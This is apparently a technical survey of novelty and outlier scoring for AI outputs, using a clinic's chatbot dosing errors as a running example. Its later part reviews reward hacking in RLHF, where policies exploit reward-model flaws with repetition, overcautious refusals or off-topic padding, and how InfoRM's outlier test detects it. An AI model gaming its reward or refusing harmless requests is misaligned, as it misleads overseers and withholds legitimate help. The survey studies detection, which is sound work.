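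A sentence encoder needs only the text, so it works on models whose hidden states aren't available through a commercial interface. It also places the outputs of different models in one space. *One Model, Many Modes* used a single encoder to score three models from three developers. A clinic that replaced its chatbot could keep its file of vectors and compare the new chatbot's answers with the old one's. If it replaced the encoder, it would have to encode all the old answers again.

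Scoring takes little compute once the reference vectors exist. Davydov and colleagues used about 8,000 GPU hours, nearly all of them to encode two pretraining corpora. Scoring all their models on one question set then took about 1.5 GPU hours. A clinic with a few hundred answers would need almost no compute for either step.

### Agreement with human ratings

Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) provide the most direct test of this score against human judgement in *Can LLM Agents Discover?* They studied AI agents working on ten machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. Each agent made up to ten attempts, or episodes, per run. An episode starts with a new plan and ends when the agent's code runs and earns a valid score.

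Three annotators with machine-learning experience rated 300 episodes for novelty against all earlier episodes in the same run. The scale ran from 0 (repeats an earlier approach with little or no change) to 4 (reframes the problem). The annotators were told to ignore code style and formatting. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.724, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The majority rating served as the standard.

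For the automatic scores, the team encoded each episode's plan and final code together with Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a general-purpose encoder. They also gave several language models the annotators' five-point scale and had them rate the episodes. The table shows Spearman correlations with the human ratings:

| Score | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as judge | 0.732 | 0.675 to 0.781 |
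| GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 0.544 | 0.460 to 0.620 |
| Encoder, distance to nearest earlier episode | 0.637 | 0.565 to 0.700 |
| Encoder, distance to centroid (mean of earlier vectors) | 0.589 | 0.510 to 0.659 |
| Encoder, mean distance to earlier episodes | 0.503 | 0.413 to 0.583 |

As a rough guide, if scores and ratings were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.637 would mean that the encoder orders two random episodes as the annotators do about 73% of the time. For GPT-5 the figure would be 77%. The intervals for GPT-5 and nearest-neighbour distance overlap, so the table alone doesn't show that GPT-5 is better. There could still be a real difference, and a paired comparison would be more likely to detect it because both methods scored the same episodes.

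GPT-5 received a written summary of each episode and detailed rules for difficult cases, while the encoder received only the plan and code. Without the examples in its instructions, GPT-5's correlation fell to 0.684. The encoder's nearest-neighbour distance had a higher correlation than the smaller judge, GPT-OSS-120B, so a judge isn't always better than an encoder.

All three distances use the same vectors, so the differences between them come from the distance rule and don't show which encoder is best. The mean can mislead. Suppose one agent has tried five different methods and then repeats one of them exactly, at a distance of 0.3 from each of the other four. The nearest distance is 0 and the mean distance is 0.24. A second agent has made five near-identical attempts and then tries something 0.15 away from each, so its nearest and mean distances are both 0.15. Mean distance therefore ranks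 the exact repeat as newer.

The rating scale treats a repeat of any earlier approach as routine, which favours nearest-neighbour distance. But Su and colleagues found a similar pattern using a different standard, the known order of their Wikipedia sets. The average distance from each text to its nearest neighbour recovered that order better than the average distance over all pairs.

Reference sets in the agent study had at most nine episodes. To measure novelty relative to human work, however, Bhushan and colleagues needed to compare each episode with 877 to 3,747 public notebooks per competition. Having GPT-5 read them all would have taken thousands of calls per episode, and they judged distance alone too likely to mistake superficial differences for new algorithms. They therefore used the encoder on summaries of the code to find the nearest notebooks, then had GPT-5 rate the episode against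 those. This is a sensible approach, but if the encoder misses the most similar notebook, GPT-5 can't correct the omission and the episode may look newer than it is.

### Scoring against a whole pretraining corpus

No judge could read the whole pretraining corpus that Davydov and colleagues use as their reference set. They studied the SmolLM and SmolLM2 model families, in versions with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Their method has three stages:

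1. Retrieval: split the corpus into overlapping chunks of 512 tokens, encode them with a sentence encoder called GIST, and find the 100 chunks most similar to the generated text.
2. Reranking: cut the generated text and those chunks into pieces of 50 to 500 tokens and compare them with ColBERTv2, a model that keeps one vector per token and matches texts token by token. Keep the highest similarity for each generated piece.
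3. Calibration: divide by the median similarity that human-written text from the same domain reaches at the same length.

The sentence encoder, GIST, only shortlists chunks here, and ColBERTv2 scores them. In more than 700 cases, ColBERTv2 ranked first the chunk that GIST had ranked second. A calibrated similarity of 1 means that the output is as close to the corpus as human text from outside it, and lower values mean more novelty.

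Calibration corrects for the effects of length and domain. Similarity scores showed systematic trends even for human text known to be absent from the corpus. Retrieval models also tend to favour short documents and information near the start of a document. Without calibration, a comparison of short maths answers with long essays would partly measure these effects. But calibration divides all scores for a given domain and length by the same constant, so it does not change the order of one model's outputs within that group and would not rearrange a pharmacist's queue of similar answers.

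Text that the models wrote without a prompt was closer to the corpus than text that continued a human passage, and it became more novel as it got longer. Correct answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, were more novel than correct answers to school maths problems, which stayed close to the corpus. The team scored only correct answers in these question sets because nonsense also lies far from the corpus. The smaller SmolLM2 models were more novel than the larger ones. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised novelty, most clearly in SmolLM2.

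One pair of answers shows how hard such scores are to interpret. Asked what happens if you swallow gum, the base version of SmolLM2 answered that it isn't harmful, which received a calibrated similarity of 4.88. The instruction-tuned version warned of a blocked digestive system and advised people with digestive conditions to be especially careful, which scored 0.51. The benchmark accepted both as correct. The second answer is longer, adds advice and makes a nearly opposite claim, and it's unclear from the score how much each difference contributed. A stock disclaimer about being an AI with no family scored 0.52. The model had probably learned it after pretraining, so it was new relative to the corpus, though familiar to anyone who reviews chatbot answers.

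There is little evidence that the scores match human intuition. One person compared base and instruction-tuned answers to 149 TruthfulQA questions without knowing which was which, and agreed with the metric on 83%. Someone who just found fuller answers more creative might have agreed about as often. The scores also depend on the choice of human text. Using a second set of approved answers reversed the order of the two instruction-tuned SmolLM2 models, although both still scored as more novel than their base versions.

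### What changes when the encoder changes

*One Model, Many Modes* provides the largest comparison of encoders on a fixed task, covering 58,090 responses from three models on four creative tasks. It scored each response against ten of the base model's responses with each of three encoders: BGE-M3, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and all-mpnet-base-v2. Spearman correlations between encoders were 0.91 to 0.94 for single responses (excluding those from ordinary sampling) and 0.97 to 0.99 for the averages of the 60 combinations of model, task and generation method.

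Two encoders whose scores have a correlation of 0.92 can still put different answers at the top of a review queue. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, the encoders would share only about 60 of their top 100 answers out of 10,000. About 40 of the 100 answers the pharmacist reads would therefore depend on which encoder was used.

Rankings of whole models or methods are more stable across encoders, because averaging cancels many differences between single outputs. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025), the originality rankings of 35 models were almost identical under two encoders (Spearman correlation 0.999). *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) tested alternative prompt phrasings meant to produce more varied outputs. They beat the standard phrasing in 80% to 92% of comparisons with one encoder and in 82%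 to 96% with another.

A training experiment also gave similar results with two different encoders. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* rewards a model for responses that differ from its other responses, and counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts is right. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, the success rate was 43.2% with a Qwen encoder, 39.7% with an OpenAI encoder and 27.0% with no novelty reward.

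Encoders can agree with each other and still miss the right differences, because encoders trained on similar pairs can miss the same ones. If none of them detects the kidney error, they will all give answer C the same low rank. In *One Model, Many Modes*, each of the three encoders had a correlation of only 0.68 to 0.70 with novelty ratings from a language-model judge.

The agreement with the judge was also much weaker among responses to the same prompt. Over all responses, BGE-M3's scores correlated at 0.79 with the judge's ratings and at 0.80 with a simple measure of word-sequence overlap. Among ten responses to one prompt from one method, the correlations fell to 0.38 and 0.37. Much of the overall agreement therefore came from differences between prompts and methods in how unusual their responses were. The judge's five-point scale, which produces many ties, may account for part of the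 drop. A clinic comparing many answers to the same dosing question would be closer to the single-prompt case, for which the comparison between encoders doesn't include a novelty figure.

Results vary more between encoders that differ more in age or training. Xiao and Fan (2025), in *Text-ADBench*, compared vectors ranging from GloVe, an early method that gives each word a fixed vector, to those from recent large language models. They found that the quality of the vectors largely determined how well detectors identified anomalous texts, while complex neural detectors did no better than simple ones such as nearest-neighbour distance. But the gap between encoders depends on the task. *TAD-Bench* (2025) found that MiniLM performed about as well as larger encoders on texts with obvious patterns, such as spam.

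The distance rule that works best can differ even among encoders meant to capture meaning. When Su and colleagues re-encoded their Wikipedia sets, mean pairwise distance with MiniLM was weak at detecting both the number of topics and how evenly the sentences covered them. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, it was reasonable at both. With E5, an encoder of similar size to the Qwen model, it was strong on evenness and weak on the number of topics. A distance rule that worked well with one encoder therefore needs retesting with each new encoder.

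## What does a classifier fine-tuned on the task treat as new?

A sentence encoder learns similarity from pairs of texts that its developers chose, and those pairs have little to do with dosing errors. If the pharmacist has already sorted past answers by kind of error, the clinic can instead use her labels to fine-tune a pretrained language model to predict the kind of error, then compute novelty scores from that classifier's vectors. This requires at least two kinds of error, because if every answer on file confuses milligrams with grams, the classifier has no distinction to learn.

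### From a classifier to a novelty score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, set out the standard recipe, which they tested on image classifiers. For the clinic's answers it would work as follows:

1. Train the classifier to predict the error kind.
2. Run every labelled answer through it and keep the vector from the last layer before the class scores.
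3. Average the vectors of each error kind to get a class mean.
4. Subtract from each vector the mean of its own class, and compute a single covariance matrix from all these offsets.
5. Score a new answer by its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, using the shared covariance.

Lee and colleagues justify the shared covariance by the form of the classifier. When Gaussian classes share a covariance, the squared terms cancel, as with logistic regression, and the class probabilities have exactly the form that an ordinary classifier computes. This makes the Gaussian model a natural guess but doesn't prove that the vectors are Gaussian.

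A novelty score needs the cancelled terms. Suppose that on one axis unit errors average 5 and spelling errors average −5, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that both are equally common. The log-odds that an answer at position z is a unit error are then 10z. At position 20 the log-odds are 200, so the classifier is practically certain that the answer is a unit error, even though it lies 15 standard deviations from the nearest mean and has a Mahalanobis score of 225.

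With an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the distance score separated familiar images from photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.899 for the classifier's confidence. Combining several layers and slightly altering each image before scoring raised the distance score's AUROC to 0.991.

### Unfamiliar requests to dialogue systems

Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, applied the recipe to text. Their classifiers sorted user requests by intent, such as asking for the weather, and had to flag requests that matched no known intent. These are historical results, from models far smaller than current ones. The table gives AUROCs for three collections of requests:

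| Classifier and score | CLINC150 | ROSTD | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, confidence | 0.915 | 0.942 | 0.924 |
| Convolutional network, confidence | 0.941 | 0.952 | 0.937 |
| Convolutional network, Mahalanobis | 0.952 | 0.981 | 0.871 |
| RoBERTa, confidence | 0.971 | 0.993 | 0.953 |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | 0.984 | 0.998 | 0.976 |

RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, was fine-tuned on the known intents. CLINC150 has 150 known intents, with about 100 training examples each. ROSTD is easier because its unfamiliar requests are mostly vague, subjective or emotional. Merging ROSTD's 12 intents into 3 left RoBERTa's AUROC at 0.998.

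SNIPS is the closest to the clinic's problem. It has only seven intents, and the team repeatedly held some back at random to serve as the new ones. Results varied most on this dataset, and they dropped when only one of two similar intents was held back, such as searching for a film screening and searching for a creative work. The detector made the same kind of mistake on CLINC150, where sending a text message is a known intent and the detector accepted "read my friend's text message" as familiar.

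Podolskiy and colleagues attribute the good results to how fine-tuning arranges the vectors. Requests with the same intent cluster tightly around their class mean, and the class means are nearly at right angles to one another. Because there are far fewer classes than coordinates, familiar requests barely vary in most directions, so even a slight offset in those directions produces a high Mahalanobis score. Unfamiliar requests had larger offsets in those directions, but only after fine-tuning.

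### What happens to an error nobody has labelled

This explanation depends on new items keeping some offset that familiar ones lack. Nothing in the training guarantees that they will. A classifier usually learns by minimising −log p_y, where p_y is the probability it gives to the correct label y. With two classes, the resulting push on an answer's vector is

(1 − p_y)(w_y − w_other)

where w_y and w_other are the weight vectors that the classifier uses to score the two classes. Every push therefore runs along one line, the line that separates unit errors from spelling errors. The other directions still change during training, because the same layers compute all the coordinates, but no term in the formula rewards keeping what they encode.

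Unit errors concern quantities and spelling errors concern names, so the classifier may sort answers largely by whether they involve a quantity. Answer C, the kidney error in leaflet wording, does involve one and might land at 4, one standard deviation from the mean of the unit errors, which would add only 1 to its score.

Suppose the pretrained vectors also had a coordinate for how well a dose suits the patient's kidneys. If familiar answers had a standard deviation of 1 on it and C had an offset of 3, it would add 9 to C's score. If fine-tuning shrank the familiar spread to 0.2 and C's offset to 0.6, the contribution would still be 9, because Mahalanobis distance doesn't change when both shrink by the same factor. With the spread at 0.2, an offset of 1.5 would raise the contribution to about 56, while an offset of 0.1 would lower it to 0.25, and C would no longer stand out from the unit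 errors. The labels don't determine which of these happens, since no training example involves the kidneys.

Adding correct answers as a third class could make matters worse for the pharmacist. A classifier that checks only for unit and spelling errors would place C among the correct answers, because C has neither.

### New styles and new classes

Whether fine-tuning helps detection depends on the type of novelty. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* shows why for an ideal classifier. Write b for a text's background features and s for its semantic features. Then

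p(y | text) ∝ p(b | y) p(s | y) p(y) ∝ p(s | y) p(y)

The background term is the same for every label, so it cancels out. If the labels are error kinds, an ideal classifier gives a milligram error the same probabilities whether the wording is casual or like a leaflet's. A real classifier's hidden vectors may still differ between the two wordings.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, measured both types of novelty with distance scores. For new styles, they paired datasets with the same labels but different sources, such as toxic comments on Twitter and on Wikipedia. For new classes, they held back some of the categories in news and user-request datasets. The table gives AUROCs for RoBERTa, averaged over four dataset pairs of each type:

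| Vectors and distance | New style or source, same classes | New classes, same source |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, Mahalanobis | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Fine-tuned, Mahalanobis | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Pretrained, nearest neighbour | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuned, nearest neighbour | 0.73 | 0.89 |

Changing the vectors reversed the pattern, while changing the distance made little difference.

Chen and colleagues count the drop in the style column as damage, because a classifier can make mistakes on text in an unfamiliar style. The pharmacist may see it as an improvement, because answer B, an old error in casual wording, belongs in that column and she would rather not read it. If all scores were normally distributed with equal spread and these Mahalanobis averages applied to a single file, an answer like C would outrank one like B about 73% of the time with fine-tuned vectors and about 20% with pretrained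 ones. The averages come from different datasets, so this only illustrates the size of the effect. Her colleague who audits changes in tone would want the pretrained vectors.

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, found the same reversal. With posts from 20 internet newsgroups as the familiar data, pretrained RoBERTa vectors detected texts from seven other datasets almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.988. Fine-tuned vectors did slightly worse on all seven. When the new texts were unseen categories from the same news source, fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.550 to 0.877 with Mahalanobis distance and from 0.816 to 0.925 with nearest-neighbour distance. The pretrained vectors were little better than chance with Mahalanobis distance but fairly good with nearest-neighbour distance. The paper reports identical figures for two of its three training methods in this test,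 possibly because of a copying error, but the third method gave nearly the same result.

Before fine-tuning, the class means of the newsgroup posts were on average only 1.5 degrees apart, so the posts formed one tight cluster and texts from elsewhere stood out against it. After one pass through the training data, the means were about 91 degrees apart. Texts from elsewhere now often fell between the class clusters, and longer training made them harder to detect. With one training method, the AUROC for detecting a dataset of sentence pairs fell from 0.955 after one pass to 0.919 after ten.

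The near-perfect results for pretrained vectors partly reflect easy tests. One of the style comparisons in both studies uses two sets of film reviews that average 19 and 230 tokens, so a word counter could separate most of them. Changes of meaning with little change of wording are much harder to detect. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* includes a test on film reviews that people edited as little as possible to reverse their sentiment. The AUROC for separating the edited reviews from ordinary ones was only 0.637 using a fine-tuned classifier's confidence and 0.535 using perplexity.

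### Lost information and buried information

Chen and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning removes information that the labels don't require. As they trained RoBERTa to classify the sentiment of film reviews, they repeatedly checked whether they could still predict from its vectors a sentence's length and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Accuracy on both checks fell as training went on, and so did the AUROC for detecting longer reviews from another source. Training the classifier's output layer before the rest of the network preserved more of this information. To measure the effect on detection, they used a threshold that 95% of familiar texts pass. The change in training order reduced the share of texts in a new style that passed from 81% to 60%, but increased the share of texts from new classes that passed from 34% to 42%.

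Information can also survive fine-tuning without affecting the distance. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on newsgroup posts after removing the group on Macintosh hardware. Detection of the removed posts was then close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.514 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.571 for nearest neighbours. Yet a linear classifier given labelled examples of those posts separated them from the familiar ones with an AUROC of about 0.91. The vectors still contained the difference, but in directions that could not be singled out from the familiar posts alone. The Macintosh posts may have fallen among the posts on IBM PC hardware, another group in the original collection, much as C falls among the unit errors.

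Other classes were much easier to detect. When Balachandran left one of four document types out of the training data for a classifier of scanned pages, Mahalanobis distance detected the missing type with AUROCs between 0.862 and 0.937. The type has to be absent from training, because the AUROC for memos dropped from 0.937 to 0.555 when they were called new but remained in the training data.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) treats this as a limit on the whole approach. Only a few directions usually help to detect a given kind of new item, and a model that has seen only familiar data typically can't infer which ones. A clinic could use earlier layers as well as the last, and Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers often separated new images better. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) scores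 how smoothly a text classifier transforms its vectors from layer to layer. That score beat the other methods on changes of style or source but did less well on new classes, so it would help the tone auditor more than the pharmacist.

Skipping fine-tuning might not expose the kidney error either. In *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, Li (2022) fitted Gaussians to the layers of pretrained RoBERTa and compared normal sentences with anomalous ones. Grammatical anomalies raised the scores, but violations of common sense made no difference at any layer. A dose that is wrong only for a patient with failing kidneys seems closer to a violation of common sense, though a larger model with more medical knowledge might register it.

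### Larger models without fine-tuning

Recent work relies less on fine-tuning. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, find that better pretrained vectors improve detection without any labels, and that the gap between their two types of detector disappears as models grow. *ReMaD* (2026) still uses class statistics but collects them from the vectors of a large pretrained embedding model, with no further training. However, the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a study in which LLaMA language models detected unfamiliar text well without fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on familiar data could improve them further.

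Better detection overall may not help the pharmacist if the improvement is in detecting changes of style. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, an older paper, compared a classifier with 110 million parameters to one with 355 million. The larger classifier was much better at detecting reviews from another source, but about the same at detecting new news categories. The researchers suspect that it had learned some background features. The comparison used only one pair of datasets for each type of novelty, and it measured confidence instead of distance.

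### Adding a new error kind to the file

Once someone has found the kidney error, the clinic can add it to the reference set without retraining. Lee and colleagues' method gives the new class its own mean and averages its covariance into the shared covariance with a weight of 1/(C + 1), where C is the number of existing classes. Later kidney errors then score as familiar if they land near the new mean.

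This works only if the old vectors already separate the new kind of error from the others. If kidney errors average 4 and unit errors average 5 on one axis, and they don't differ on any other, the two classes overlap almost completely. An unrelated new error whose vector falls in the same region will also look familiar. To separate the classes, the clinic would have to retrain the classifier with kidney errors as a labelled class and then recompute every vector on file.

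## What does a reward model's hidden state treat as new?

To train a classifier, the pharmacist has to name the kind of error in every answer on file. A reward model can be trained on simpler judgments of which of two answers to the same question is better. Many teams already have a reward model, because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses one to score a chatbot's outputs during training. The reward model's last hidden state is a ready-made vector for a novelty score.

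### How a reward model learns from pairs

Developers usually start from a language model already fine-tuned on example answers. They add a layer that turns its last hidden state h into a single number, the reward r = w · h, where w is a learned list of weights. If the preferred answer in a pair has reward r⁺ and the rejected one r⁻, the model's probability for that preference is

p = σ(r⁺ − r⁻) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r⁺ − r⁻))

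Training minimises −log p over many such pairs. This pushes the preferred answer's hidden state by (1 − p)w and the rejected answer's by −(1 − p)w, so all the pushes run along one line, as they did for a two-class classifier. The rest of the hidden state comes from earlier training and from side effects in the shared layers.

A difference at right angles to w leaves the reward unchanged, but a distance computed on the whole vector still includes it. So a novelty score based on a reward model's hidden state also measures differences that don't affect the reward.

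A reward model has an advantage over many uses of a sentence encoder because it takes the question and answer together as input. Answer C (the kidney error in leaflet wording) is wrong only for a patient with failing kidneys. If the question mentions the kidneys and the answer doesn't, an encoder given only the answer can't detect the mismatch.

### Why length may count for more than kidney function

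Preference labels record which answer people chose but not why. People often favour detailed answers, and detailed answers tend to be longer, so a reward model can predict many labels from length alone. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a case of reward misgeneralisation, in which several rules fit the same labels and the model learns one that people didn't intend.

If the longer answer wins 70% of the clinic's pairs, a model that looks only at length can cut its average loss from 0.69, the loss from guessing, to 0.61. Kidney function might decide one pair in a thousand, so learning about it would hardly change the loss. Annotators without pharmacy training might even prefer C if it reads well, and the model would then learn to reward the error.

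### The information bottleneck in InfoRM

InfoRM is a reward model designed to discard what people's preferences don't depend on. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extend the 2024 version and add a new outlier test. Both versions maximise

I(Z; Y) − β I(X; Z | Y)

X is the text, Z is a compressed vector, and Y is the preference label. I(Z; Y) is the mutual information between Z and Y, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The second term is the information Z carries about the text beyond what the label accounts for, and β sets how heavily it is penalized. This design is called an information bottleneck.

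Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for long texts, so the researchers train on an approximation:

1. A layer converts the last hidden state into a mean mⱼ and a standard deviation sⱼ for each of 128 or 256 coordinates.
2. The model draws each coordinate as zⱼ = mⱼ + sⱼεⱼ, where εⱼ is random noise from a standard normal distribution.
3. A small network computes the reward from z.
4. Training maximises log p minus β times a penalty for each of the two answers.

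The penalty for one answer is the sum, over all coordinates, of

½ (mⱼ² + sⱼ² − 1 − log sⱼ²)

The KL penalty is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1, but then z is noise that contains nothing about the text. A coordinate could record a yes-or-no feature by using a mean of 1 for yes and −1 for no, with a standard deviation of 0.5, which would add about 0.82 nats to the penalty.

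The objective limits how much information z can hold. A model that guesses has log p = −0.69 and no penalty, and log p can never exceed 0, so a trained model that beats guessing on the whole objective has an average weighted penalty below 0.69 per pair. At β = 0.1, the value that worked best in the 2025 experiments, the two unweighted penalties together average less than 6.9, or about 3.5 per answer. That is about 5 bits, enough to sort answers into 32 equally common groups or to record about four yes-or-no features at the penalty per feature given above.

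This limit is very small for a clinic that wants to distinguish many kinds of error. If no preference pair depended on kidney function, recording it would use up part of the limit with no benefit. But the limit applies to the noisy vector and to the average training answer, so an unusual answer can still land far from the rest.

The objective doesn't specifically exclude length, so z may keep it if it helps predict the label enough to outweigh the penalty for storing it. But once z records how detailed an answer is, length may add too little to be worth keeping. In the 2025 experiments, chatbots trained with InfoRM wrote substantially shorter answers than those trained with a standard reward model. This suggests that InfoRM relies less on length, though z may still contain some information about it.

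### How well the compressed model judges content

The 2025 paper also compares the accuracy of the two kinds of reward model at picking the better answer. The table gives percentages, with the standard model first and InfoRM second:

| Base model | Held-out helpfulness pairs | RM-Bench | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 73.6, 73.7 | 62.1, 63.3 | 40.6, 46.9 |
| Llama3-8B | 73.4, 73.6 | 61.1, 61.5 | 44.0, 45.3 |
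| Mistral-7B | 73.7, 73.6 | 61.8, 62.2 | 47.9, 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.7, 74.4 | 65.6, 66.2 | 53.9, 54.5 |

On pairs like those used in training, the two models are about equally accurate. InfoRM can evidently discard a lot of information without getting worse at predicting preferences.

The other two columns are the relevant ones for the pharmacist. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model's scores reflect subtle differences in content rather than differences in style, which is close to the contrast between answers B and C. InfoRM scores only 0.4 to 1.2 points higher than the standard model on this test. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, the collection of questions that invite misconceptions, stays between 45% and 55%. These figures describe the final reward, and the vector may contain information that the reward doesn't use. Still, they give little reason to expect factual errors to stand out in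 this space.

### The outlier test

The policy learns during RLHF to produce outputs with high rewards. It can do so by exploiting flaws in the reward model instead of writing better answers, which is known as reward hacking. Miao and colleagues designed their 2025 test to catch this during training:

1. Collect responses from the model before reinforcement learning and compute their compressed vectors.
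2. Fit a Gaussian to these vectors.
3. Compute the squared Mahalanobis distance from this Gaussian for each response written after reinforcement learning.
4. Find the probability p that a familiar response would lie at least that far out, using the chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are coordinates.
5. Count the response as an outlier if p is below 0.01.

The share of outliers, which the paper calls MOP, indicates how severe the reward hacking is. The chi-squared distribution applies because, for Gaussian data, the squared distance is a sum of squared independent standard normal values.

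With 128 coordinates, the cutoff is a squared distance of about 168. If C lies 3 standard deviations out along one direction, it has about a 4% chance of being an outlier, compared with 1% for a familiar answer. To reach the cutoff half the time, C would have to lie a little over 6 standard deviations out.

In a batch of 10,000 answers, the test would also pick out about 100 familiar ones by chance, which is as many as the pharmacist has time to read. She could rank the answers by distance instead, but C would still be hard to find. The share of outliers is much more useful for showing that a whole training run has gone wrong.

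### Reward hacking as an outlier

The 2025 experiments covered four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and fifteen datasets of prompts. In every combination, responses that gamed the reward appeared as outliers in InfoRM's compressed space. Normal responses from the same models stayed close to those from before reinforcement learning, so the outliers don't just reflect the extra training.

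In a standard reward model's space, the points were more scattered, and outliers didn't reliably correspond to gamed responses. In 2024, Miao and colleagues had also found only a weak link between outliers and gamed responses in reward models without a bottleneck.

The choice of distance also mattered. For Llama2-7B on the AlpacaFarm dataset, Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the gamed responses from the others. Euclidean distances for the two groups overlapped heavily, and cosine distances clustered near zero for all responses.

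Mahalanobis distance can have this advantage over Euclidean distance when gamed responses move in directions where earlier responses barely vary.

The cosine result is harder to explain. The penalty pulls the vectors towards a cloud centred on zero, where they should point in many different directions, but cosine distances near zero suggest that they all pointed roughly the same way.

The 2024 version instead measured outliers by grouping the new responses into clusters, taking the Euclidean distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest earlier response, and adding up these distances, weighted by cluster size. The later comparison suggests that plain Euclidean distance is a poor choice in this space, but it didn't include the nearest-neighbour version.

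### How much the evidence supports

The results are presented as plots, without an AUROC or a count of how many gamed responses the test catches. Many use t-SNE, which reduces vectors to two dimensions and is designed to keep close neighbours together. It doesn't preserve larger distances, so a wide gap in the plot may not be wide in the original space. The histograms of Mahalanobis distance are better evidence because they use the full compressed vectors.

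The comparison with the standard reward model also rests on a plot. A standard model's last hidden state has thousands of coordinates, while InfoRM's vector has 128 or 256, so part of the difference could come from size. A fairer test would reduce the standard vectors to the same size with an ordinary method and report AUROCs for both.

Two adjustments besides the bottleneck may have made the outliers easier to see. The researchers apply a further mapping to the compressed vectors, partly to make gamed responses easier to distinguish. They also enforce an approximately Gaussian shape by keeping only responses inside a high-probability ellipsoid.

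If the data were already Gaussian, this filter would do little harm. With 128 coordinates, dropping the outermost 5% of reference responses would raise the share of familiar responses counted as outliers from 1% to about 1.4%. The effect could be much larger if the clinic's file contained many unusual but legitimate answers, because the filter would remove them and similar answers would then look new.

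GPT-4 labeled which responses were gamed, using instructions that listed three signs: severe repetition, overcautious refusal of a harmless request, and straying far from the question. In one example from the paper, a user asks what soil suits a cactus. The answer describes the soil, wishes the user happy plants, and then explains how to move a succulent outdoors.

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), from the same research group, also used GPT-4 to label gamed responses in dialogue. GPT-4 couldn't identify gamed summaries precisely, so the paper used InfoRM to label those, which means the results on them aren't an independent test of InfoRM.

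None of GPT-4's three signs concerns whether a claim is true. The experiments suggest that InfoRM's space could help a clinic notice that its chatbot has started refusing dosing questions or padding its answers, but they don't test whether a fluent, relevant answer with a new factual error would stand out.

### Choosing which outputs people label

Distance in a reward model's space also has a statistical meaning. Suppose the true reward is w · h and the labelled pairs give an estimate ŵ of the weights. Let D be the sum of ddᵀ over those pairs, where d is the difference between the two vectors in a pair. If (ŵ − w)ᵀD(ŵ − w) is at most B, then the error in the reward of an answer with vector h is at most

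√B × √(hᵀ D⁻¹ h)

The second factor has the form of a Mahalanobis distance from zero. When an answer's distance is large, its reward is uncertain given the existing labels. Miao and colleagues use a version of this argument to justify penalising distant responses during training.

The same quantity can help a team choose what to label next. Under the preference model above, a new label adds information in proportion to p(1 − p)ddᵀ. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model gives two answers equal chances of winning and 0.09 when it gives one a 90% chance. A useful pair therefore has an uncertain winner and a difference d in a direction that earlier pairs covered poorly.

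*Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies classical methods of this kind, known as experimental design, to a reward model's final-layer features. It compares eight ways of choosing pairs, using two datasets and three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two classical design methods were among the best and gave stable results across the set-ups.

More recent papers differ on which pairs to prefer. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours near-ties, where the predicted rewards are almost equal, because they are the most ambiguous. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) proposes two methods that favour large predicted gaps in quality, because such pairs are good material for fine-tuning. Its pipeline matched or beat fixed datasets with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. The first approach is meant to learn preferences from few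 labels, and the second to produce a better chatbot.

Both aims differ from finding new kinds of mistake. Suppose the reward model gives C and a correct answer almost the same vector, so their difference d is close to zero. An experimental design method would put the pair near the bottom of the queue. A method that selected only near-ties would put it near the top, but alongside every pair of equally good answers.

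## What do the generating model's own activations treat as new?

A reward model reads an answer after another model, the policy, has written it. The policy computes hidden states for every token as it writes, and a team that runs the policy on its own machines can save them. These states contain information that the finished text lacks. They also depend on the choice of words, most of all in the last layers.

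### What the hidden states contain

Each of the policy's hidden states depends on all the text before it, including the prompt. Its activations, like a reward model's, can therefore reflect kidney failure that is mentioned only in the patient's question. An encoder given only the answer would not have that information. But an unusual question can also make a correct answer look new. For example, a faultless answer to the first question about a newly approved drug might go to the top of the pharmacist's queue.

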